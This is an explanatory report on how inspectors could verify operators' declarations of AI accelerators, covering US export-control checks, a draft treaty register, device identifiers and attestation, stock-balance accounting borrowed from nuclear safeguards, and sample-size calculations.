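# Physical Inspections and Repair Records as Checks on Declared AI Accelerators

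## What is declared, and who checks it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence, chiefly trillions of multiplications and additions, many done at once. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are well-known examples. The most capable AI models need so many of these processors that governments now treat them as strategic goods. The United States restricts their export, and some researchers want states to agree on limits to their use. Neither policy can work unless somebody knows who holds accelerators and where. The obvious way to find out is to ask the operator, the company or body that holds the equipment, for a declaration, which is a formal statement of which accelerators it has, where they are and what condition they are in. An inspector, who may be a government officer, an international official or an accredited private auditor, then has to establish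 whether the declaration is true.

Some of this checking can be done remotely, because a busy data centre draws power and gives off heat, and a device that is switched on can prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it (attestation). These methods don't work for equipment that isn't operating, such as a boxed device, a faulty one awaiting repair or a retired one. Checking that equipment mostly means visiting the site, finding the device and comparing it with the records that the operator, the manufacturer and the repairer have kept.

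### From chip to rack

An accelerator leaves the factory as a package of silicon and memory a few centimetres across. In the common data-centre version of the H100, the package sits on a small circuit board to form a module. Eight modules plug into one server, and several servers fit in a rack, a steel cabinet about two metres tall. Newer designs are denser. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a whole rack sold as one product, with 72 accelerators spread over 18 trays and connected by links fast enough that software can run on them almost as if they were one machine. Each accelerator contains two separate pieces of silicon.

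The accelerators in one NVL72 can defensibly be counted as one rack, 18 trays, 72 accelerators or 144 pieces of silicon. A declaration therefore has to settle on a unit of account, the object it counts. The choice matters when hardware breaks, because technicians who replace a module leave the server around it in place, with the same serial number on its case. An operator that declares only servers could swap every accelerator inside them without changing its declaration.

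Large projects need thousands of devices because one device is slow relative to the job. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real training run probably achieves about half of that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That would take one H100 about 250 years, or a thousand H100s about three months. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take around 23,000 H100s a hundred days.

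Scher and colleagues argue that a serious project is hard to run on unnoticed equipment, because accelerators are expensive and specialised and frontier work takes thousands of them. This makes declarations worth checking. Because the numbers are so large, an inspector can also tolerate some error, since losing track of one device changes nothing but losing track of a few hundred might.

### How a declaration can be false

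The operator declares its devices in a register, which lists their identifiers, locations and status, and inspectors check against it. As in nuclear inspections, the declaration must be both correct, meaning that what the operator declared is true, and complete, meaning that the operator left nothing out.

A declaration can fail in four ways:

- A declared device is absent. The operator may have sold it abroad, or may simply have sent it for repair and forgotten to update the entry.
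- A device is present but undeclared, either on the site that inspectors visit or in a building that nobody has mentioned to them.
- A device is not what its label indicates. US prosecutors allege a case of this kind against three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, involving replica servers with genuine-looking stickers.
- The stated condition is wrong. An operator might list working devices as scrapped to take them out of the count, or list dead ones as working to cover for live ones that have left.

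Undeclared equipment is a failure of completeness, and the other three are failures of correctness. An inspector tests correctness by picking an entry in the register and looking for the object, and tests completeness by picking an object on the floor and looking for its entry. An inspector who works only from the register will miss equipment that isn't on it. Even a perfect search of one building gives no evidence about what is in another.

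Counting alone is a weak test because missing devices and undeclared ones can cancel out. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 devices, has secretly sold 50 of them, and keeps 50 undeclared ones in the same hall. A count still gives 1,000. Checking serial numbers against the declaration would expose both problems, provided the numbers are trustworthy.

A discrepancy is any difference between the register, other parties' records and what inspectors observe. Many will be innocent, such as when a technician replaces a failed module at night and logs it the following week, or a clerk mistypes a digit. A checking system would soon exhaust everyone involved if it treated each of these as a violation, but it would be useless if it accepted every discrepancy, so it depends heavily on whether other records can explain the difference.

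### Checks under US export control

US export control is the closest thing to such a system today. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. If the regulations restrict a product for a given destination, the exporter needs a licence and must name the buyer and the quantity in the application. BIS can also carry out an end-use check. Officials visit a prospective buyer before BIS grants the licence to see whether the business is genuine, or visit after delivery to confirm that the approved user has the goods and is using them as stated.

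US export controls cover certain servers and high-bandwidth memory as well as accelerators, and can extend to goods made entirely abroad with US technology, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to store, conceal, service or dispose of a controlled item while knowing of a violation connected with it, and "knowing" includes being aware of a high probability of one. The prohibition therefore still applies to a smuggled accelerator after it has failed or been put in storage.

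BIS holds licence applications and the electronic filings that exporters submit for each shipment. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), these show cumulative shipments, not what is on a site now. If a data centre has received 4,000 devices over three years, returned 150 to the manufacturer and scrapped 50, the shipping total is still 4,000. The general record-keeping rule did not fill this gap when the paper was written, because its list of required records, in section 762.2(a) of the regulations, did not include inventory logs.

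No single company holds a device's full history either. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors and a scattered network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald note that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the goods. Exporters must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. Still, once a device has passed through two or three owners, tracing it requires records from foreign firms, which may be impractical to obtain without their governments' help.

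One group of operators, Data Center Validated End Users, does have to keep something like a register. BIS vets these operators in advance so that they can receive controlled hardware without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they must maintain inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald in September 2026, though the details may have changed since. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in January 2025, updated the programme, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. BIS never enforced that scheme and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in a rule that also amends the regulations on validated end users and record-keeping.

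That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is the most recent large change. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds exporters, but BIS is collecting comments and may still revise it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the movement of goods to a user or place that it has not approved. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule gives inspectors a named buyer and a quantity on file for more shipments to the places they are most likely to want to inspect.

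Under the same rule, the number of devices at a site can itself determine whether a licence is needed. Exporters need one to supply accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster report the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 of them, or 95 eight-device servers. An operator near the threshold has a reason to understate how many devices it holds or, because linked data centres count together, to describe two connected halls as separate.

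In January 2026, however, BIS relaxed its license review policy for some exports to China itself, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Congress may soon add a duty to verify location through the Chip Security Act, which was not law as of 9 December 2026. That day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House had included the Act in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. Inclusion is a strong sign that the Act will become law, but not a guarantee. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to strip a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

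The Chip Security Act could lead to routine physical inventories of exported accelerators, or to none at all. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a writer with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported accelerators. "Periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination would qualify, but so would remote location checks, and the department would choose among roughly four options. The December text may differ from the March version.

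### How few visits BIS can make

BIS has little capacity for visits, whatever Congress decides. Avellar and Grunewald write that, as of July 2026, the agency was struggling to carry out its existing checks, mainly because it lacked money and modern computer systems. The White House asked Congress to give the bureau $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not be enough.

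Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the whole $450 million would buy about 14,400 H100s, far fewer than the largest AI clusters contain. The money has to pay for licensing and enforcement across every kind of dual-use product, not only accelerators. BIS posts few officers abroad to make end-use checks, and they too cover all of these products, often for several countries each.

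Avellar and Grunewald accordingly rate on-site inspection as highly effective but would save it for high-risk exports and cases where something already looks wrong. They would leave much of the remaining work to exporters and to private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation scheme yet exists. They would also use remote methods. Video inspection is cheaper than a visit and easier to stage. Another method estimates a device's location from how quickly it answers a trusted server. It could run almost continuously, but it offers little visibility while devices are in transit or in a warehouse, which is also where this kind of record-keeping has its worst coverage.

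### Checks under a possible international agreement

A treaty might also require states to declare their accelerators, though no such treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues have drafted one in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they say the political will for their proposal does not yet exist. The draft is useful here because it spells out what a state would have to declare.

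Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. To enforce this, states would locate their existing accelerators, track new ones from the factory and place all but the smallest groups of them in monitored facilities. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of the type, quantity, location and serial numbers of its accelerators, and it would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the devices. To find unregistered equipment, the coalition would use supply-chain records, intelligence, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, whether or not the state has declared them.

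Completeness matters much more here than in export control. BIS mainly asks what happened to particular goods shipped by particular sellers, while a treaty register has to cover every accelerator in a country, including those made there that never appeared in an export filing. The margin for error is also much smaller. Scher and colleagues would forbid groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, which would fit in a van. One such group poses little danger, since at half its rated speed it would take about four years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, but someone could later combine many groups that were each small enough to overlook.

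A more mundane difficulty is that devices get replaced during the 90-day interval. In a facility with tens of thousands of devices, some will fail each quarter, some will go back to the manufacturer, and replacements will arrive with different serial numbers. An inspector who arrives on day 80 has a list that was accurate, at best, on day one. Unless the operator can produce dated repair and shipping records for the weeks in between, the inspector can't tell whether a listed device was routinely replaced or has gone missing.

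## Matching an observed device to its record

To check whether a listed device is still on site, an inspector has to match a device in the hall to an entry in the register. Usually the inspector reads a number off the equipment and looks for it on a list. What a match proves depends on which number the inspector reads and who supplied the list.

### The order of an on-site check

Avellar and Grunewald describe a check in four steps, which either BIS or an accredited private auditor could carry out.

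The operator first submits its export licence, a statement of how it will use the accelerators, an inventory list with serial numbers, the shipping and receiving logs, and a rack map showing where the equipment stands in the hall. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors and supplies their credentials. Ten thousand accelerators fill 1,250 eight-device servers, most of which look the same from the front, so an inspector without a map could spend a day looking for one serial number. By submitting the map, the operator also commits in advance to a position for every device, so the inspector can pick a position at random and check whether the right device is there.

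On the day of the inspection, the inspectors check the credentials of the people who meet them, count the devices and read the serial numbers of a random sample. The sample size depends on how small a loss they want to detect. They compare the serial numbers with the operator's equipment database and its reports to BIS. They also look for signs of tampering on the labels and test whether the equipment works.

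The inspectors then photograph what they have verified, embedding the time and location in each picture, and take screenshots of the matching inventory records. Their report lists the serial numbers they verified, the discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any follow-up they recommend. Avellar and Grunewald would keep all of this in a BIS database, where officials could consult it before renewing a licence. A later team could also compare a rack with its earlier photograph.

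A visit can be useful even when records are poor. An inspector may know only that a very large number of accelerators should be at an address, but Avellar and Grunewald note that a building too small to hold them is already grounds for investigation. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts without cooling, so a small office with an ordinary electricity connection can't be running them, though it might be storing some.

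Inspectors don't always have to travel to the device. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests taking the selected devices to a neutral site after the operator has removed storage drives and other sensitive parts. Operators that don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres might prefer this. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar check called a random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the user 24 to 48 hours to ship those devices to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A device that arrives in time was very probably in the country when the request went out. The method should work as well for a boxed spare as for a device in use. However, BIS would need a central registry of who owns which serial number, and the receiving office would need staff who can recognise a replica.

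### What each identifier proves

An inspector may be able to read five identifiers for the same accelerator. They vary considerably in how hard they are to read and to forge.

| Identifier | What a match supports | Access and power needed | Resistance to copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carton label | Somebody assigned this box to the listed device | Sight of the box; no power | Very low. Anyone can print a label, and the box may be empty |
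| Server serial number | This is the listed server case | Sight of the case; no power | Low. It is usually a sticker |
| Module serial number | This is the listed module | An open server, usually switched off | Low for the sticker alone; better if it agrees with the number in software |
| Number stored in the device and read by software | The server reports a device with this number | A working server, plus a driver or management controller | Moderate. The operator controls the software that displays it |
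| Attestation | A chip holding a key certified by the manufacturer has answered | A working, powered chip and a way to send it a challenge | High, unless somebody extracts the key |

Nvidia prints a serial number on every data-centre accelerator. According to its guide *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023), the sticker on card versions is near the mounting bracket and has a barcode. In an eight-device server, the modules sit inside the case, so reading their labels normally requires shutting the server down and opening it. An operator may object to losing eight accelerators for an hour, especially if a training run is using them.

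Alternatively, an inspector can read the serial number through software. Nvidia's nvidia-smi program lists the accelerators in a server, and according to Nvidia's documentation, the serial number it displays matches the printed one. An inspector who compares the two can therefore catch somebody who has only moved a sticker. The program also displays a second number, the UUID, which appears on no label. If the register contains both the serial number and the UUID, a forger has to do more than print stickers. The UUID is of little use for a dead device, though, because the inspector has no way to read it.

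Nvidia-smi needs an operating system and a driver. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, which may be able to list the accelerators without either. According to Nvidia's guide, some servers have no such controller, and some controllers can't read an accelerator's serial number.

A more serious weakness is that these readings pass through software that the operator runs. A dishonest operator could alter this software to print whatever the register contains. Inspectors could reduce this risk by starting the server from their own disk, but the operator would then have to interrupt its work and let outside software run on its equipment.

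Attestation removes the need to trust that software. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with measurements of the firmware it is running, and the inspector uses the certificate to confirm that the signature was made with the private key. The random number must be new each time, or an operator could record an answer and replay it after selling the device. Nvidia's attestation documentation describes such keys and certificates in the switch systems that connect GB200 accelerators, and Intel (2026) offers a service for attesting H100s and B200s remotely. The technology exists mainly for cloud customers who want to know that their data is on genuine, uncompromised hardware.

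Before an attested key can stand in for a serial number, the manufacturer has to disclose which key belongs to which number. The inspector also has to establish that the answer came from the device being inspected, because a server could pass the challenge over the network to a genuine chip in another country. Disconnecting the server from the outside network before sending the challenge would prevent the simplest version of this trick.

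Shavit writes that hardware security specialists generally expect attestation to fail against an attacker with unlimited physical access to the chip, which an operator has. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved problems. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out. But Shavit adds that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide from a later examiner. This is a good reason to combine attestation with visits, even at sites where every device is switched on.

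Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening devices quickly by serial number and confirming them by attestation. That seems right for working equipment. For a faulty module on a shelf, the inspector has only the label, the hardware's appearance and other people's records.

### Servers, boards and modules

An inspector can't tell from a server's serial number whether all its accelerators are inside. Suppose servers A and B hold eight accelerators each, and two in A fail. A technician replaces them with two working ones from B to return A to service, and sends the failed ones for repair. A now has eight accelerators and B has six. Both servers still have the correct labels, and a register that lists only servers still implies 16 accelerators, although the hall has 14.

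This is sensible maintenance, and a register has to allow for it. It should list each module under its own number and treat the server and slot as details that can change. On some systems nvidia-smi can help by reporting each accelerator's slot and tray and the serial number of the case that contains it. This information is sometimes missing. In one sample output in Nvidia's guide, the field for the case's serial number is blank.

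Even a module number may not identify a single accelerator. Nvidia warns in its documentation that several accelerators on the same board may share one serial number, and it advises administrators who want a consistent identifier to use the UUID or the device's electronic address in the server. If a rack had 72 accelerators mounted in pairs, and each pair shared a number, a list of serial numbers would have 36 entries. An inspector who counted each entry as one accelerator would miss half the accelerators.

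Chemical arms control has had the same kind of mistake. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their trade in certain chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW guidance (2022) lists, among the causes of conflicting declarations, states reporting the weight of a whole mixture instead of only the controlled chemical in it. If an exporter declares 100 tonnes of a solution and the importer declares the 30 tonnes of controlled chemical in it, 70 tonnes appear to be missing. Similarly, if a manufacturer reports boards and an operator reports accelerators, their counts will differ even if both are honest and careful.

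### Three lists

An inspector can compare up to three lists: the devices the manufacturer shipped, those the operator declared, and those inspectors observed. The comparison is valuable because different people compile the lists. An operator can falsify its own declaration, but it would need help from others to make the manufacturer's list match.

The manufacturer's list is currently the hardest to use, because so many accelerators reach their operators through resellers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* proposes a central registry that would record each device's serial number, owners and transfers, starting at the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* would add a rule that the last recorded holder of a device is responsible if it is diverted. A reseller would then have a strong reason to make sure the registry listed its customer.

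Without a registry, auditors must reconstruct a device's route from contracts, transport documents and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald propose doing this for a random sample of devices, but they rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

If all three lists are available, a serial number can appear on some and not others in six ways.

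| Shipped to operator | Declared at site | Observed | Mismatch | Possible innocent cause | Possible violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | Missing device | It left for repair yesterday | The operator sold it secretly |
| Yes | No | Yes | Undeclared device | It arrived after the last update | The operator is hiding capacity |
| Yes | No | No | Unaccounted shipment | The operator sent it to another site | Somebody diverted it on arrival |
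| No | Yes | Yes | Untraced device | The operator bought it second-hand | It is smuggled, or its number is false |
| No | Yes | No | Paper device | A clerk mistyped the number | The operator invented an entry to pad the total |
| No | No | Yes | Unknown device | A supplier lent it for testing | The operator acquired it covertly |

A typing error in a recorded serial number creates two mismatches. The mistyped number matches no physical device, and the real device appears undeclared. Inspectors can look for pairs of unmatched numbers that differ by a digit or two and remove them from the list of mismatches before investigating the rest.

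A duplicated identifier, where two accelerators carry the same number, doesn't show up as a gap in any list. Nvidia describes its serial numbers as globally unique, so unless the two accelerators share a board, at least one of the labels is wrong. The accelerators may be at different companies' sites, and an inspector who visits only one site would not see the duplication. To find such cases, somebody has to combine all operators' declarations and search for repeats.

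A correct device may also be in the wrong place. A technician may have moved an accelerator from rack 14 to rack 41 without updating the rack map, which is a minor fault in the records. If the accelerator turns up at a different site, the operator may have broken the terms of its licence, even though the device is genuine and still belongs to the approved company.

Experience with chemicals suggests that mismatches would be very common at first. The importing and exporting states each declare how much of a chemical they traded, and the OPCW compares the figures. For trade in 2022, the OPCW (2024) found discrepancies in 592 of the 835 transfers above the declaration threshold (71%), involving 94 states. A discrepancy does not by itself show that chemicals were diverted. Comparisons should be much more reliable for accelerators, because accelerators have serial numbers, while the chemical declarations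 give only total quantities.

Much of the comparison can happen before anyone visits a site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, describes a routine called transit matching in its *Safeguards Glossary*. The agency pairs each reported shipment of nuclear material with the corresponding receipt. Twice a year, it sends states the results and asks about any reports it could not match. A body that did the same for accelerators could clear up most late entries and typing errors by correspondence.

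### The stock balance

Inspectors also need to know how many devices should be present on the day of the visit. They can calculate this from the last verified stock and the movements since then:

Expected stock = opening stock + received − transferred out − sent for repair + back from repair − destroyed

Suppose a site had 10,000 accelerators at the last inspection. Since then it has received 1,200, transferred 300 to other sites, sent 60 for repair and got 40 back. It also holds destruction certificates for 80.

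10,000 + 1,200 − 300 − 60 + 40 − 80 = 10,800

The inspectors count every device and find 10,742, so 58 are missing. On investigation, the shortfall might break down like this:

- 23 went to the repairer in the days before the visit, and nobody had entered them yet. The repairer's receiving log lists all 23 serial numbers.
- 16, in two new servers, are still on a lorry. The operator recorded them as received when the invoice arrived.
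- 8, in one server, had moved to another of the operator's sites, where staff had logged the arrival.
- 7 are in a test laboratory that the counting team did not visit.
- 4 have no explanation.

Only the last four seem possibly lost, and even they may only be misplaced. The investigation depended on serial numbers, because if the repairer had confirmed only that it received "23 accelerators", the operator could have used the same delivery to explain a different gap.

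The figure of 58 is also a net result, and it may conceal a larger problem. Let *M* be the number of expected devices that the inspectors can't find, and *U* the number of devices that they find but did not expect. If every device has its own number, then:

*M* − *U* = 10,800 − 10,742 = 58

If the records list 10,800 devices and inspectors count 10,742, there could be 58 missing devices and no unexpected ones, or 200 missing and 142 unexpected. Even a count of exactly 10,800 would show only that the number of missing devices (*M*) equals the number of unexpected ones (*U*). An unexpected device may have an innocent explanation, such as a repairer sending back a replacement with a new serial number. It may also be an older or broken accelerator that the operator brought in to replace one it sold.

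The balance also depends on the recorded movements being accurate, so an operator that sells 50 accelerators and records them as destroyed leaves no gap. Each figure therefore needs its own evidence, preferably from the other party to the transaction. In the example, the 20 devices sent for repair and not yet returned should be with the repairer, and an inspector can ask to see them there.

### What nuclear accounting does differently

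The IAEA uses almost the same calculation. It calls the difference between the recorded and the measured stock "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

Here *PB* is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, *X* is everything added, *Y* is everything removed, and *PE* is the physical stock at the end. For the accelerators above, *X* is 1,240 and *Y* is 440, so MUF is 10,000 + 1,240 − 440 − 10,742 = 58.

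The IAEA expects MUF to differ from zero in a plant that processes nuclear material as powder or liquid, because scales and chemical analyses are imperfect and some material sticks to the inside of the pipes. The expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant. If a reprocessing plant handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, one standard deviation would be 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors at such a plant have to decide whether a difference is too large to be measurement error.

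Accelerators are more like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, which are separate objects that inspectors can count. According to the IAEA's glossary, MUF for such items should be zero, and any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that needs investigating. The 58 missing accelerators are about 0.5% of the stock, which would be well within normal error at a plutonium plant, but in a data centre they are 58 specific devices, each with a serial number and a physical location.

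Nuclear inspectors can check what is in a container without relying on its label, because uranium and plutonium give off characteristic radiation that a detector can identify. A switched-off accelerator has no such signature, so accounting for accelerators can be exact but relies much more heavily on the identifiers being genuine.

### Separating mistakes from violations

When a discrepancy appears, the operator should get some time to explain it. The period should be long enough for an honest operator to obtain a receipt from a repairer or carrier, but too short for a dishonest one to buy replacements. Until the explanation arrives, inspectors could seal a rack or a storeroom, much as the IAEA sometimes uses seals to "freeze" material that it hasn't yet verified.

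How an operator corrects its records also matters. IAEA rules require each correction to identify the earlier entry it changes, so both the mistake and the correction remain visible. If an operator overwrites the register instead, an inspector can't tell whether someone fixed a typing error months ago or falsified the record just before the visit.

The explanation then needs a second source that the operator doesn't control. For a device that is supposedly out for repair, this would be the repairer's log, showing the serial number and a date before the inspection. Inspectors should get the log directly from the repairer, because the operator could forge a copy.

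Inspectors can test the explanation on a repeat visit, when the two servers on the lorry should be in their racks, with serial numbers that match the delivery note. A second visit also helps them spot patterns in the errors. Honest mistakes should produce both surpluses and shortages, and affect old and new models alike. If the errors are always shortages, and always involve the most valuable accelerators, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation.

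Most findings will probably be about paperwork. The OPCW carried out 196 inspections of chemical industry sites in 2023, and in 116 of them inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Ten raised issues that needed further attention. None resulted in what the organisation calls an "uncertainty". The OPCW also ignores small differences between importers' and exporters' figures. In one example in its guidance, a correction reduces the gap to 15 tonnes, too small to count as a discrepancy, but the exporting state still has to amend its declaration.

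A similar tolerance for accelerators would save work, but a dishonest operator could learn the limit and stay just below it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address the related problem of a state building up a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. They suggest that partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, could deter this. Under their proposal, before any penalty, inspectors would ask for clarification, then investigate the site or organisation more intensively, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its computing clusters while they investigate.

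Inspectors can recount every device at a facility, which is one of the more intensive options. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's whole physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of a full recount would give operators good reason to keep their records in order.

Some discrepancies never get a satisfactory explanation. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and ten years later the OPCW's Director-General concluded that the declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete". Twenty issues remained open at the end of 2023. For two and a half years the OPCW had been unable to hold its next round of consultations, mainly because Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. In a case like this, a single gap in the records might not prove a violation, but the state's refusal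 to let inspectors resolve the gaps is evidence about its intentions.

In nuclear accounting, the stock physically present at the end of one period becomes the opening stock for the next, so a loss in one period would not appear in the next balance. The IAEA therefore also adds up MUF over several periods. If the site in the example lost four accelerators every 90 days, each balance would look almost perfect, but the total after a year would be 16. That is the most H100s that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep together outside a monitored facility.

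## How many devices to check

Inspectors will rarely have time to check all 10,000 devices in a large hall. If they check a random sample, they may miss the false entries, which are register entries whose device is absent or doesn't match its description. The risk depends mainly on how many devices they check and how many entries are false.

### The chance of missing every false entry

Suppose a register lists ten devices, two of the entries are false, and an inspector checks three at random. The first entry checked is true with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are true, and if the second is also true, six of the remaining eight are. The inspector therefore finds nothing wrong with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%.

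For a sample of *n* devices from a register of *N*, of which *D* are false, the same reasoning gives:

P(miss all) = C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* objects from *a*. This formula, called the hypergeometric formula, is exact, but it's awkward to solve for *n*, the number the inspector needs.

An approximation is easier to use. Each false entry has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If the escapes were independent, all *D* would escape with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*D*</sup>. Let *b* be the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will accept. Then:

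*n* = *N*(1 − *b*<sup>1/*D*</sup>)

The IAEA (1982) gives this formula in its technical manual on safeguards, the agency's term for nuclear inspection and accounting. In the manual's example, a plant has 12,000 items containing 20 kilograms of uranium each. Somebody who wants 1,500 kilograms has to empty at least 75 of them. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing all 75 need to check 470 items.

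The approximation slightly overstates the sample size needed, because the escapes aren't quite independent. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the exact formula saves at most three checks in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

For a register of 10,000 accelerators, the approximate sample sizes are:

| False entries | Checks for a 50% chance of finding at least one | For 90% | For 95% |
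| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| 100 | 70 | 230 | 295 |
| 16 | 420 | 1,340 | 1,710 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,060 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |

Inspectors will probably catch an operator that has sold a tenth of its accelerators by checking 30 devices. If it has sold only ten accelerators, they have to check more than a quarter of the devices in the hall.

### Why small diversions are costly to find

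Unless *D* is very small, the sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry is roughly 3*N*/*D*, so halving the number of false entries doubles the number of checks. The sample size depends mostly on the share of entries that are false. If 1% are false, about 300 checks are enough whether the register lists 10,000 devices or a million. But if a register of a million devices has only 100 false entries, the sample rises to about 29,500. A large operator can therefore hide a given number of missing devices more easily than a small one.

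Sampling fewer accelerators doesn't reduce the physical work proportionally. A random sample of 2,590 accelerators would include devices from about 1,140 of the hall's 1,250 eight-device servers, and the operator might have to shut down each server sampled. Even 295 accelerators would be spread over about 266 servers. Once inspectors open a server, they may as well read all eight labels. The extra readings help a great deal if the missing devices came from many different servers, but hardly at all if the operator emptied whole servers.

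The number of devices to check depends on the smallest diversion that inspectors are expected to detect. The IAEA bases its threshold on roughly the amount of material needed for one bomb. Accelerators have no equally natural threshold, and the rules described earlier imply very different ones. With a register of 10,000 H100s, inspectors would need about 40 checks to detect the loss of 760, roughly the US licensing threshold for data centres. They would need about 1,710 checks to detect the loss of 16, the limit for unmonitored groups in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

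The acceptable chance of failure is also a choice. In a training course on the *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), the required detection probability is 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium but 50% for low-enriched uranium. At a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, where 15 would have to be missing to reach the quantity of concern, a 50% chance of detection requires only five measurements. If the same devices stayed missing, five visits with fresh samples would raise that chance to about 97%. Even the 50% chance from a single visit might deter an operator that could lose a valuable licence.

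In these calculations, "detection" means finding at least one false entry. The IAEA manual uses this definition because it keeps the sample as small as possible, but doesn't specify what inspectors should do next. They might check everything in the affected group, or give the operator time to correct its records before another visit. Some false entries will be clerical errors. If such errors affect one entry in 200, a sample of 295 has about a 77% chance of including at least one. Inspectors still have to follow up every mismatch, because it may be the only sign in the sample that 100 devices are missing.

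### Checks that can be fooled

The figures so far assume that an inspector who looks at a false device always recognises it. Let *r* be the probability of recognising it. Each false entry now escapes with probability 1 − *rn*/*N*, and the required sample becomes:

*n* = *N*(1 − *b*<sup>1/*D*</sup>) / *r*

If inspectors recognise a false device only half the time, they need twice as many checks. For the 10,000 accelerators, the samples of 30, 295 and 2,590 become 60, 590 and 5,180. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a search for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. With a detector that recognises a warhead 90% of the time, scanning a random tenth of the satellites gives about a 37% chance of finding at least one of five warheads. When the sample is a small part of the whole, only the product of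 the recognition rate and the sampled fraction matters.

Checking more devices improves detection only up to a limit. If four devices are false and each check independently has a 50% chance of detecting a false device, inspectors who check the entire hall still have a 6% chance of missing all four.

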